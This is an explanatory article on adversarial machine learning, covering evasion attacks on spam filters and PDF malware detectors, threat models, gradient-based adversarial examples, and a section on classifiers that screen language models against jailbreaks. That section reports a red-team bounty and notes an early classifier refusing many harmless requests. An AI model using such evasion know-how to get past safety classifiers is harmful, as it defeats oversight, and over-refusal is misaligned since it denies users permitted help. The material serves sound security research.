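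A spammer who can send test messages does much better. The spammer starts with one message that passes the filter and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The resulting message is only just spam. The spammer then adds each dictionary word to it separately and keeps the words that make it pass. With the example filter, a spammer who started from "meeting agenda" and "free winner" would arrive at "free" alone, which scores 1.0. Adding "meeting" brings the score to −0.2 and adding "agenda" brings it to exactly 0, so both get the message through. Adding "minutes" leaves it at 0.2, so the procedure misses that word. A longer version also compares good words with spam words to find the good words with the largest weights.

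| Attack | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback, best public word list | 112 words | 149 words |
| Test messages, any good words | 59 words after 3,083 queries | 20 words after 4,262 queries |
| Test messages, best words | 29 words after 61,982 queries | 9 words after 68,987 queries |

Whether 60,000 queries is a lot depends on how much spam they help get through. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if it gets 10 million spam messages through, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. These filters were also the same for every user, so a word list that works on one account works on all of them. That would not be true of the personal filters Graham had in mind.

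Someone choosing by test score alone would have picked the maximum entropy filter, which missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter at the same rate of false alarms. But once the attacker could send test messages, it was much easier to evade than the naive Bayes filter, and nine words could defeat it.

In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how the number of queries an attacker needs grows with the size of the problem. The attacker has one input that the classifier blocks and one that it passes, and each departure from the ideal message carries a penalty. The attacker wants the version with the lowest penalty that still passes, and need not reconstruct the classifier to find it. Lowd and Meek count this as feasible if the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features.

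If a linear classifier's features can take any value, an attacker can feasibly get as close as they like to the easiest change that flips the label. The best attack changes only one feature, the one with the largest weight relative to how hard it is to change. The attacker finds it by measuring how far each feature has to move before the label flips.

Yes-or-no features are harder. Even deciding whether a particular feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete. But when every change counts equally, the attacker can always find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from a message that passes and lists how it differs from the spam they want to send. They undo any difference that isn't needed, then try to replace two differences with a single new one, and stop when neither step gives a message that passes. If a disguise with fewer than half as many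 changes existed, one of its changes would have to have a larger effect than two of the current ones combined, and the attacker would already have found that replacement.

On the Hotmail filters, an attacker using 1,000 common words typically needed about 25,000 queries and 34 changes against naive Bayes, and 10,000 queries and 12 changes against maximum entropy. In the worst run, the attacker made 50% more changes than the minimum. The attack could not start in 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, because features outside the message body determined the label. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to get around this by starting from different messages.

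### Retraining and even weights

Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining to be an effective remedy. In their test, adding up to 100 words per message from a list of the 1,000 best words for evasion made naive Bayes block 87% less spam and maximum entropy 99.9% less. After they retrained the filters on mail that included disguised spam, both blocked about as much as before the attack. The experiment doesn't seem to have let the attacker look for new words afterwards, so it shows that a filter can adapt to a known list. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that filters can adapt faster than spammers can find new lists.

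Dalvi and colleagues had simulated many rounds of their game with a spammer who could add words, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that spammers used heavily stopped looking legitimate to the filter, so the spammers dropped them. Once the words were gone from spam, they looked legitimate again a round later.

Spammers also used methods that neither model covered. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached images. The example filter finds none of its five words in such a message, so the message scores −1.0 and passes. Defenders responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then obscured the text with noise, much as websites distort letters to keep out automated visitors.

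Another early defence was to spread the weight more evenly over the features. A spammer who adds k words can lower the score by at most k times the size of the most negative weight, so shrinking that weight forces the spammer to add more words. Lowd and Meek scaled their weights so that a total of −1 would get the median blocked message through. The most negative weight was −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter. A spammer therefore had to add at least eight words to get that message past the naive Bayes filter, while two might have been enough for the maximum entropy filter.

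Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, warned against giving any single feature too much weight, partly because sensors fail. They thought simply evening out the weights was too generic, and used game theory to find the features whose loss would harm a classifier most. By 2009 the idea had appeared at the anti-spam conferences, in Kolcz and Teo's *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*.

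Suppose the example filter's engineers set "meeting", "agenda" and "minutes" to −0.6 each. The message with all five words now scores 2.5 − 1.8 = 0.7, so the filter blocks it. But a colleague's message asking whether you are free for a meeting scores 2.0 − 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.4, so the filter blocks that too. With the original weights, that message scored −0.2 and got through. Some words are better evidence than others, and a filter that has to weight them evenly loses some of that information.

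Lowd and Meek saw the same trade-off on real mail. When they trained the maximum entropy filter to use smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words to evade it, though the filter remained easier to evade than naive Bayes. They expected still smaller weights to make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail. The defence also works against only some kinds of attack. If an attacker can change every feature slightly, rather than a few features a lot, the effect depends on the sum of all the weights, which evening them out need not reduce. *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* therefore advises choosing the penalty on the weights to match the kind of attack.

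### The case for nonlinear classifiers

All these attacks work because a word lowers a linear classifier's score by the same amount whatever else the message contains. According to Biggio and Roli, the idea that nonlinear classifiers might resist evasion better was becoming more popular around 2010. Šrndić and Laskov's 2013 tests of a PDF classifier seemed to confirm it.

PDF files have a tree-like internal structure, and each feature of the classifier recorded whether a particular path through that tree was present. For example, malicious files often contain the path /OpenAction/JS, which makes the file run a program as soon as somebody opens it. The classifier used 6,087 such paths. It was a support vector machine (SVM) with what is known as an RBF kernel, which scores a file by comparing it with stored training files:

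g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 if the stored file xᵢ is malicious and −1 if it is benign. Training determines the importance αᵢ of each stored file and the constant b. The exponential is 1 for identical files and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The classifier labels a file malicious if its score is above zero. In the main laboratory test, it missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and wrongly flagged 10 of about 90,000 benign ones.

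Šrndić and Laskov then tested attacks by someone who knows the whole model but can only add to a file, because removing parts might break the exploit. Their strongest attack took the file that the classifier most confidently classified as benign and copied all its features into each of 5,000 malicious files. The number of malicious files it missed rose from 28 to 30. (The paper gives this as a success rate of 0.025%, although two in 5,000 is 0.04%.) Against a linear SVM, the same attack cut detection to about 50%. Decision trees, which classify a file through a series of yes-or-no questions, were so easy to evade that Šrndić and Laskov advised against using them for security at all. An attacker can read the tree, find a question whose "yes" leads to the label "benign", and add that feature.

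They said they had no rigorous explanation for the RBF classifier's "surprising robustness". They guessed that it was robust because the attacker controls only the paths in the file, while the classifier works with a complicated transformation of them that is hard to reverse. They also suggested that models that are easier to interpret might be easier to evade, since the tree was the easiest of the three models to interpret and the RBF classifier the hardest.

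### Following the gradient

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, showed that an attacker doesn't need to reverse the transformation. Šrndić and Laskov were among the co-authors. Earlier methods of finding evasions had covered linear classifiers and others for which the inputs with one of the two labels form a convex region, that is, one without dents or holes, as *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out. The new method needed only a score with a gradient. It starts with a malicious file x⁰ and solves this problem:

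minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The distance d measures how much the attacker has changed, and d_max is the most they may change. PDF files must also satisfy x ≥ x⁰, because the attacker can add things but not remove them. The attacker pushes the score as low as possible instead of stopping just below zero, since a defender could catch a file that barely passes by moving the threshold slightly.

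The attacker changes the file in small steps against the gradient of the score until the score stops falling. If a step leaves the allowed region, the attacker moves back to its edge. When features are whole numbers, such as counts, the attacker picks the allowed change closest to a step against the gradient.

For a linear classifier the gradient never changes, so the method amounts to adding the best good word over and over. For the RBF classifier, the gradient is

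∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

Each step against the gradient moves the file towards stored benign files and away from stored malicious ones. Stored files very far from the current one have almost no effect on the direction. The direction changes as the file changes, so the attacker recalculates it after every step. The attacker can do this without understanding the model, which weakens the suggestion that a model is safer because it is hard to interpret.

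Descent can go wrong, because the score may level off before it reaches zero, or lead the attacker to strange inputs unlike any training example, where an estimate of the score is unreliable. Biggio and colleagues therefore added an optional "mimicry" term, which rewards inputs that resemble known benign files:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), over n benign files xᵢ

The function k measures similarity, h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and λ sets how much weight similarity gets. Adding the term usually requires more changes to the input but makes evasion more likely to succeed.

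The experiment used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, with counts of about 100 keywords as features. Each classifier was set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of benign files. Linear SVMs nearly always failed after 5 to 10 added keywords, however strongly training had penalised large weights. SVMs with an RBF kernel withstood somewhat more additions but also failed as the number rose towards the limit of 50. The additions are easy to make in an actual file. For instance, inserting comments raises the count of one keyword common in legitimate files, and inserting pages raises the count of another.

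Neural networks at first seemed much more robust. But their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so gradient descent never got started on many malicious files. Adding the mimicry term made evasions far more common. Testing with the plain attack alone would therefore have overstated the networks' robustness.

The attacker didn't need the exact model either. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on only 100 files, labelled by the classifier under attack, and evasions built against the substitute worked almost as often. Biggio and Roli describe this as the first experiment to show that attacks transfer from one model to another. Biggio and colleagues also used the method to make a linear SVM misclassify a handwritten 3 as a 7.

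The earlier test was misleading because its attack suited linear classifiers. Copying a benign file's features into a malicious file adds many negative weights to a linear classifier's score, and they count in full whatever else the file contains. In an RBF classifier, the effect of each feature depends on the others, so features that make one file look benign may do little for a file that still has all its malicious parts. An attack that ignores this can fail even when a successful change exists. As Biggio and Roli put it, a system's resistance to an attack not aimed at it is not useful evidence of its resistance to stronger attacks that are. The figure of two extra misses in 5,000 was correct for that attack, but it was a mistake to treat it as a property of the classifier.

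The 2013 gradient experiment attacked a different detector. It used keyword counts instead of structural paths, and 1,000 files instead of hundreds of thousands. On its own, it refuted the general belief about nonlinear models but did not show that this particular detector could be evaded. Biggio and Roli report that Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey, adds that having to learn a substitute model makes such attacks less effective, but they can still work very well.

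Their other assumption, that an attacker starts with a malicious file and makes it look benign, was challenged in 2013 as well. In *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013) introduced "reverse mimicry", in which the attacker starts with a benign file and hides malicious content inside it. They tested it on several existing PDF detectors and found that it easily defeated those that relied on a file's structure.

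## The threat model: what the attacker wants, knows and can change

Calling a classifier "robust" means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. PDF malware detectors, for example, looked robust or fragile depending on which attack researchers tried.

Whether an attack on the five-word spam filter succeeds depends on which changes the attacker can make. The filter gives a message containing "free" and "winner" a score of 2.5. If the sender can only add words, and at most two, the lowest score they can reach is 0.3, so the filter still blocks the message. If they can make any two changes, including misspellings, they can disguise both "free" and "winner", which lowers the score to −1.0 and lets the message through. An attacker with a different goal, getting a colleague's harmless message containing "free" and "meeting" blocked, only has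 to get "winner" into it, which raises its score from −0.2 to 1.3.

All the changed versions of an input x that a threat model allows make up its perturbation set, Φ(x). The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = share of test examples (x, y) for which the classifier answers y on every x′ in Φ(x)

With a different Φ, the same classifier gets a different robust accuracy.

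### From Barreno's taxonomy to NIST's

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks along three axes, using a network intrusion detector as its example. The first, influence, is whether the attacker alters the training process or only probes the finished classifier. The second, specificity, is how narrow the attacker's goal is, ranging from getting one particular intrusion past the detector to getting any intrusion past it. The third is the type of harm. An integrity attack gets intrusions past the detector, while an availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the detector becomes useless and its operators may switch it off.

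Biggio and Roli kept most of this but treated the attacker's knowledge as a separate dimension. They also added constraints on what the attacker may change, since modified malware, for example, must still work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for the field, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The current edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) treats predictive systems such as classifiers separately from generative ones such as chatbots.

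| | Barreno and colleagues | Biggio and Roli | Vassilev and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Integrity or availability; one target or any | Also privacy; any wrong label or a particular one | Integrity, availability or privacy; also misuse, for generative systems |
| Knowledge | Not an axis; the attacker knows the learning algorithm | Training data, features, algorithm and learned weights | Full ("white-box"), partial ("gray-box") or minimal ("black-box") |
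| Capability | Influence over training, or none | The same, plus limits on changes to the data | Control of training data, labels, model, source code or test inputs; ability to send queries |

Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the learned classifier errs, whereas evasion changes the input to a classifier that is already trained. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack in which researchers put long runs of ordinary words into spam. Once a filter had trained on these messages, it treated the words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail. Frequent retraining, which Lowd and Meek recommended as a defence against evasion, therefore gives a poisoner regular opportunities. A backdoor attack combines the two methods. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and gives them a false label, then later puts the same patch on any image they want the classifier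 to mislabel. Kearns and Li's 1988 theory concerns poisoning by these definitions, because its attacker corrupts only training examples, although the NIST taxonomy lists it as an early instance of evasion.

### Full knowledge, partial knowledge and queries

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the features, f the learning algorithm and w the learned weights. An attacker with full knowledge knows all four. An attacker with partial knowledge typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, collects similar data, and trains a substitute classifier to practise on. An attacker limited to queries sends inputs and observes the labels or scores the classifier returns, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did.

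Biggio and Roli argue that the last kind of attacker still has some knowledge, although papers sometimes describe them as having none. The attacker knows what the classifier is for, and so roughly what data its builders used. They must also have some idea of which changes could affect its output. For example, if a malware detector watches what a program does when it runs, adding code that never runs will have no effect.

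Few outsiders see a deployed classifier's weights, but researchers still test against attackers with full knowledge because this is the worst case and because secrecy is hard to rely on. Barreno and colleagues doubted that keeping the training data secret would help much, since an attacker who knows the algorithm may learn enough from a few well-chosen probes. But researchers can also assume too much knowledge. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that a social media site might ban a user at the first attempt to upload a forbidden picture. A defence against someone with unlimited attempts and a copy of the model may solve a harder problem than the site has.

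Published results may also exaggerate what queries can achieve. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-only attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than research papers reported. It attributes the gap to several common mistakes in those papers.

### Security evaluation curves

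A threat model usually includes a limit, such as the number of words a spammer may add. Any single limit is somewhat arbitrary, so Biggio and Roli recommend measuring performance at many limits and plotting the results as a security evaluation curve. Here are invented figures for two spam filters that block equally little legitimate mail:

| Words the spammer may add | Spam blocked by filter A | Spam blocked by filter B |
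| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 97% |
| 5 | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 58% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 74% |
| 40 | 0% | 35% |

An ordinary test shows only the first row, where filter A is better. Filter B is ahead by the time spammers can add five words, and when they can add twenty, it blocks about six times as much spam as filter A.

The better filter depends on how much of the spam is disguised. If spammers add ten words to a share p of their messages, filter A blocks 99 − 41p percent of all spam and filter B blocks 97 − 7p percent, so B is better once p exceeds 2/34, or about 6%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison of three image classifiers. One defended classifier was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another was not the best choice at any rate of attack, although it was more robust than the undefended one.

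The calculation treats p as fixed, which is optimistic. If an email provider installs filter A because few spammers currently disguise their messages, spammers will find that disguises work very well, and p will probably rise.

The figures on a measured curve are upper bounds, because a better way of choosing the ten words would lower them. Results sometimes show that the attack was weak. A spammer who may add twenty words can stop at ten, so a filter can't really do better against that spammer than against one limited to ten. Gilmer and colleagues call a result that suggests otherwise "hardness inversion" and found it in several papers, including some that reported more robustness against attackers with full knowledge than against those limited to queries.

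A curve also covers only one kind of change. The table has no results for either filter on messages whose text is inside a picture.

### Reactive and proactive defence

The makers of real filters dealt with such pictures only after spammers had started sending them. This is reactive defence, in which designers study an attack after it appears and adapt the system to it. Biggio and Roli list ways to do this faster, such as retraining often, having experts check the classifier's decisions, and running honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable services that attract new spam and malware for study.

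Reactive defence always comes too late for the first victims, but it can protect later ones if attackers settle on a method that doesn't depend on the defender's classifier. The attackers' inputs then come from a fixed source, so defenders can collect examples and train on them, as they would for any other change in the data. Gilmer and colleagues note that several methods for detecting altered images work under this condition but fail when the attacker sees the detector first.

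Before release, designers using proactive defence write down a threat model, simulate the attacks it allows, fix what they can, and repeat. The filter that Dalvi and colleagues built in 2004 was an early example.

Their simulation covered added words, added characters and synonyms, but not pictures. A simulation can miss an attack because nobody thought to include that kind of change in the perturbation set, or because the search did not look in the right part of the set. More computing power and better search help only with the second problem. Biggio and Roli, who count unforeseen attacks among the unknown unknowns, suggest checking afterwards whether real attackers behave as assumed in the threat model.

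Gilmer and colleagues propose a partial test of defences against unforeseen attacks. Designers could list many kinds of change that leave an image's subject recognisable, keep some of them out of training, and test the classifier on those. This shows whether a defence works against changes that were not used in training, though the designers still had to think of those changes themselves.

### The case against tiny changes

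By 2018, most research on defending image classifiers used a single threat model. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly, for example by altering no pixel by more than a small amount ε. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that followed these rules, many of which said they were improving security. They then looked for a real product whose attackers would have to work this way. They sorted attackers by what they may submit:

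| What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A given input, changed so little that nobody could tell | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Anything that would not look suspicious to a person | Getting a banned person past face recognition while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam and malware |
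| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is cropped. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so the result doesn't have to resemble an original. The most common example in the papers was a stop sign with subtle alterations that a self-driving car misreads, but a vandal can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them over.

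Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that the standard rules leave out. They took the best defence then known for MNIST's handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under its own rules, and altered only the background, leaving the digits easy to read. The classifier got none of the altered images right. Drawing a line across a digit at a random angle also caused a misclassification, typically after six attempts.

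An attacker can even succeed without changing any inputs, by submitting ordinary ones until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many of the defences they reviewed increased the classifier's error rate on ordinary images, which made this attack easier.

### Small changes as a minimum

Defenders of the standard rules can reply that a classifier should at least withstand tiny changes. An attacker who may alter a picture in any way that keeps its subject recognisable may also alter it imperceptibly. The small perturbation set is therefore part of the larger one, so a classifier's robust accuracy can't be higher on the larger set than on the smaller.

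Tiny changes are also convenient to study because the right label stays the same, so nobody has to ask a person what the new image shows. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 critique, had helped to introduce the small-change problem as a toy version of the real one, hoping that solutions would carry over. The critique reports that they mostly haven't. In a note of his own, Goodfellow defends the work as useful basic research that may matter for security later. He also disagrees with his co-authors about ordinary errors. He thinks security depends on how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error, rather than on how many errors there are.

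A classifier that meets this minimum may still fail against larger changes, and if it also makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, it may do worse against the attackers it actually faces. The reply also assumes that the attacker can make any tiny change, but a vandal with stickers can't set every pixel that a car's camera records, and a malware writer can't adjust a program's features one by one without breaking it.

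### What real attackers do

The best-known study of actual practice, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), supports the critics. In it, researchers from universities and companies including Meta and Norton argue that "actual attackers use simple tactics", whereas research papers concentrate on powerful algorithms.

One of their cases is a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. The detector sends pages it is unsure about to human analysts. According to Vassilev and colleagues' summary, the researchers found 100 adversarial pages among 4,600 that the image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation.

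This is good evidence that attackers use simple tricks, but weaker evidence that they use nothing else. The sample contains only pages with uncertain detector scores. An attack that pushed the score as low as possible, like the gradient attack on PDF detectors, would have produced a confident wrong answer, so the page would never have reached an analyst.

Attacks on face recognition look similar. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. According to US prosecutors, one man used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. None of these attackers needed to keep their images close to an original.

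Researchers have evaded several commercial malware detectors, including one from the security company Cylance, but the NIST taxonomy classes these evasions as demonstrations that did not lead to attacks in the wild. Malware writers have long encrypted and scrambled their code to avoid detectors of every kind. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the view that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. It adds that outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients and that these detectors aren't built to answer outsiders' queries.

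An attacker without gradients can still search for changes that fool the classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models such an attacker as one who tries random changes and keeps the best one at each step. Attackers may use simple methods, such as cropping and blurring, mainly because these still work. If so, a detector that learned to handle them would give attackers a reason to try harder.

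### Classifiers that screen language models

Companies that run large language models also use classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. Attackers try to get past them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give help it would normally refuse. Attackers can write any prompt they like, so a threat model that limits them to tiny changes doesn't apply.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system built at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The attacker in their threat model wants a "universal" jailbreak, one that gets detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a dangerous field, such as chemical weapons. They argue that a non-expert would need reliable help with many steps, so one leaked answer matters much less.

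The training data is largely synthetic. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate requests and answers of each kind. They added translations, paraphrases and machine-written attacks, along with harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms. One classifier checks the user's input. Another checks the answer as the model produces it, repeatedly estimating how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate gets too high.

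Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with about the full detail. Participants did extract some harmful information, so the system was robust only as its threat model defined robustness.

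That early version also refused far too many harmless requests. The researchers then trained a more practical one and tested it automatically:

| Measure | Without classifiers | With the later classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out jailbreak attempts refused | 14% | Over 95% |
| Refusals in ordinary traffic | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points more |
| Computing cost of running the model | Baseline | 23.7% more |

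For a service handling a million requests a day, 0.38 percentage points would mean about 3,800 extra refusals, most of them presumably false alarms.

The two sets of results come from different versions. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused too much, while the low rate of extra refusals was measured on the version tested automatically. The 95% is a held-out test score for attempts like those the researchers assembled. People who could study the new version and adapt to it might succeed more often.

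The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), aims to provide this protection with less computation. It runs a compute-intensive classifier only on content that a lighter check has flagged, and evaluates each answer in the context of the conversation. It also uses probes, small classifiers that read the language model's internal activity. OpenAI has described a similar system, which starts with a fast classifier that checks whether content concerns biology. For future versions, *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests training on data that better represents real traffic and on more machine-generated attacks.

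## Adversarial examples in deep networks

The classifiers that screen language models are deep networks, and much of what researchers know about fooling such networks comes from experiments with images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ran the first of these experiments in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to learn what a network looks for in an image, not to study security, so they searched for the smallest change that would alter the image's label. The search found changes that people could hardly see, although the researchers had expected it to change the background or the shape of the object.

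### The closest misread image

Pixel values in these experiments run from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. For an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change r that solves this problem:

minimise the length of r, subject to the network labelling x + r as l and every pixel staying between 0 and 1

Nobody can find the exact smallest change r that makes a large network assign label l to an input. One approximation is to minimise a weighted sum of the length of r and the loss for label l, trying different weightings to find a small r that still produces the label.

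The search turned randomly chosen photos into near-identical copies that AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, labelled "ostrich". Across 64 examples, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. It succeeded on every image tried, for every network studied.

One small network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST misread only 1.54% of test digits, but changes averaging 0.065 per pixel made it misread every digit in the training set. Random noise more than four times as large made it misread only 4.3% of them. Even noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits left about half of them correctly classified. Tests with random noise alone would have made such networks seem very robust.

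A linear classifier was about as fragile as the deep networks, needing changes of size 0.062 to misclassify digits. Penalising its large weights heavily during training raised the required change to 0.14, but the classifier then got 20% of ordinary test digits wrong.

### Three definitions

Szegedy and colleagues called their altered images "adversarial examples". Other researchers have since used the term more broadly, and three definitions are now common.

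The original one is the smallest change that flips the label. Biggio and Roli think this is a good way to study how sensitive a classifier is, but a poor way to assess its security, because an attacker who may change an image by a certain amount has no reason to use less. They prefer to look for the most confident error within a limit:

maximise (highest score of any wrong label − score of the right label), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

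The third definition comes from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) and covers any input "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer and colleagues adopted it. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow writes that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping with the 2013 paper and that he now prefers this broader meaning. The definition requires only the intention to fool the model, so failed attempts count and a classifier's error rate on adversarial examples can be below 100%.

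The definitions disagree about some simple cases:

| Input | Smallest change that flips the label | Most confident error within a limit | Designed to cause a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 4 that a scanner blurred and a network reads as a 9 | No, because a smaller change would almost certainly work | Probably not, even if the blur is within the limit | No, unless somebody blurred it for that purpose |
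| An image halfway between a 4 and a 9 | Possibly, even if the classifier is perfect | Only if the limit is too generous | No, because neither answer is a mistake |
| An unaltered photo that a network misreads | Yes, with a change of zero | Only if no allowed change gives a more confident error | Depends on why somebody took or chose it |

The ambiguous image is a problem for the first definition because any classifier that uses both labels has a boundary between them, so for every clear 4 there is a closest image that it calls a 9. Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, makes this his first objection to definitions based on distance. A limit on the change helps only if it is small enough to preserve the right answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy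 against changes of up to 0.7 per pixel. Changes that large can turn every picture into the same grey square, which no classifier could label correctly, so the reported accuracy showed only that the attack was weak.

Goodfellow gives his own example of a misread photo, an apple in a mesh bag. A state-of-the-art vision model tagged it only as "material", while his family could tell it was fruit and guessed an apple. He counts the photo as an adversarial example because he went out of his way to find a setting that would fool the model. If somebody had taken the same photo while unpacking their shopping, the model's mistake would be an ordinary error. Under the first definition, the photographer's purpose doesn't matter. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the smallest change that produces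 an error is zero for the 20% of images it already gets wrong.

Evans would drop distance and ask whether the altered input is still the same thing in reality. For malware, his group could check this by opening each altered PDF on a virtual machine and watching what it did. One simple insertion disguised 162 of 500 malicious files. Researchers have no such automatic check for photographs, so they mostly assume that a picture close enough to the original shows the same thing.

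### Three ways to measure a change

Researchers use three main measures of closeness. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 distance is the number of pixels changed. The table below compares them for MNIST's 28 by 28 pixel images. Its last two rows are Goodfellow's measurements, which leave out the digit 1 because many 1s look like 7s.

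| Change | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel by 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 784 |
| Every pixel by a random amount up to 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 784 |
| From one digit to a different one, for the closest pair by each measure | 0.76 | 2.83 | 63 |

By Euclidean distance, a handwritten 4 covered in faint noise is further from its clean original (4.8) than one person's 4 is from another's 9 (2.83). Counting the changed pixels has the same problem. The L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel, ranks the noisy 4 as closer, because erasing or drawing a stroke requires large changes to a few pixels. Goodfellow favours L∞ because limiting it stops an attacker from making such changes. He also thinks the limit should be as large as possible without changing the right answer, since the aim is to test many inputs and the changes needn't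 be invisible.

Each measure leaves out something that people notice. L∞ does not reflect how many pixels change, nor L0 the size of the changes. L2 is the same for a faint haze and a short, dark stroke if their squared pixel changes add up to the same total. Gilmer and colleagues also note that moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change by any of these measures.

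### One step along the gradient

Szegedy's search needed many rounds of calculation for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster method by starting from a linear classifier, whose score, w·x, is the sum of each feature times its weight.

Suppose an attacker may change each feature by at most ε. Adding a change η to the input adds w·η to the score. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker moves each feature by the full ε, downwards if its weight is positive and upwards if it is negative. With n features and weights of average size m, the score falls by

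ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

If a classifier has 10,000 features with weights of size 0.01, changing each feature by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2. An input that scored +1 then scores −1, and its probability under the logistic formula falls from 73% to 27%.

If the attacker picks the direction of each change at random, the 10,000 contributions of 0.0002 mostly cancel out. Their sum typically grows with the square root of their number, so the score moves by about 0.0002 × 100 = 0.02. The chosen change moves the score 100 times as far as the random one, although both change each feature by the same amount. With a million features, it would move the score 1,000 times as far.

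A deep network's loss isn't a linear function of the pixels, but for small changes it is approximately linear:

loss(x + η) ≈ loss(x) + g·η

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The same reasoning now applies with g in place of the weights, except that the attacker wants the loss to rise:

x′ = x + ε × sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. It finds the worst possible change of that size for a linear classifier with two labels, and an approximation of it for a deep network.

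The approximation worked well enough to do great damage:

| Classifier | Limit ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier, MNIST digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Deep network, MNIST digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Deep network, small colour photos (CIFAR-10) | 0.1, on rescaled pixels | 87.15% | 96.6% |

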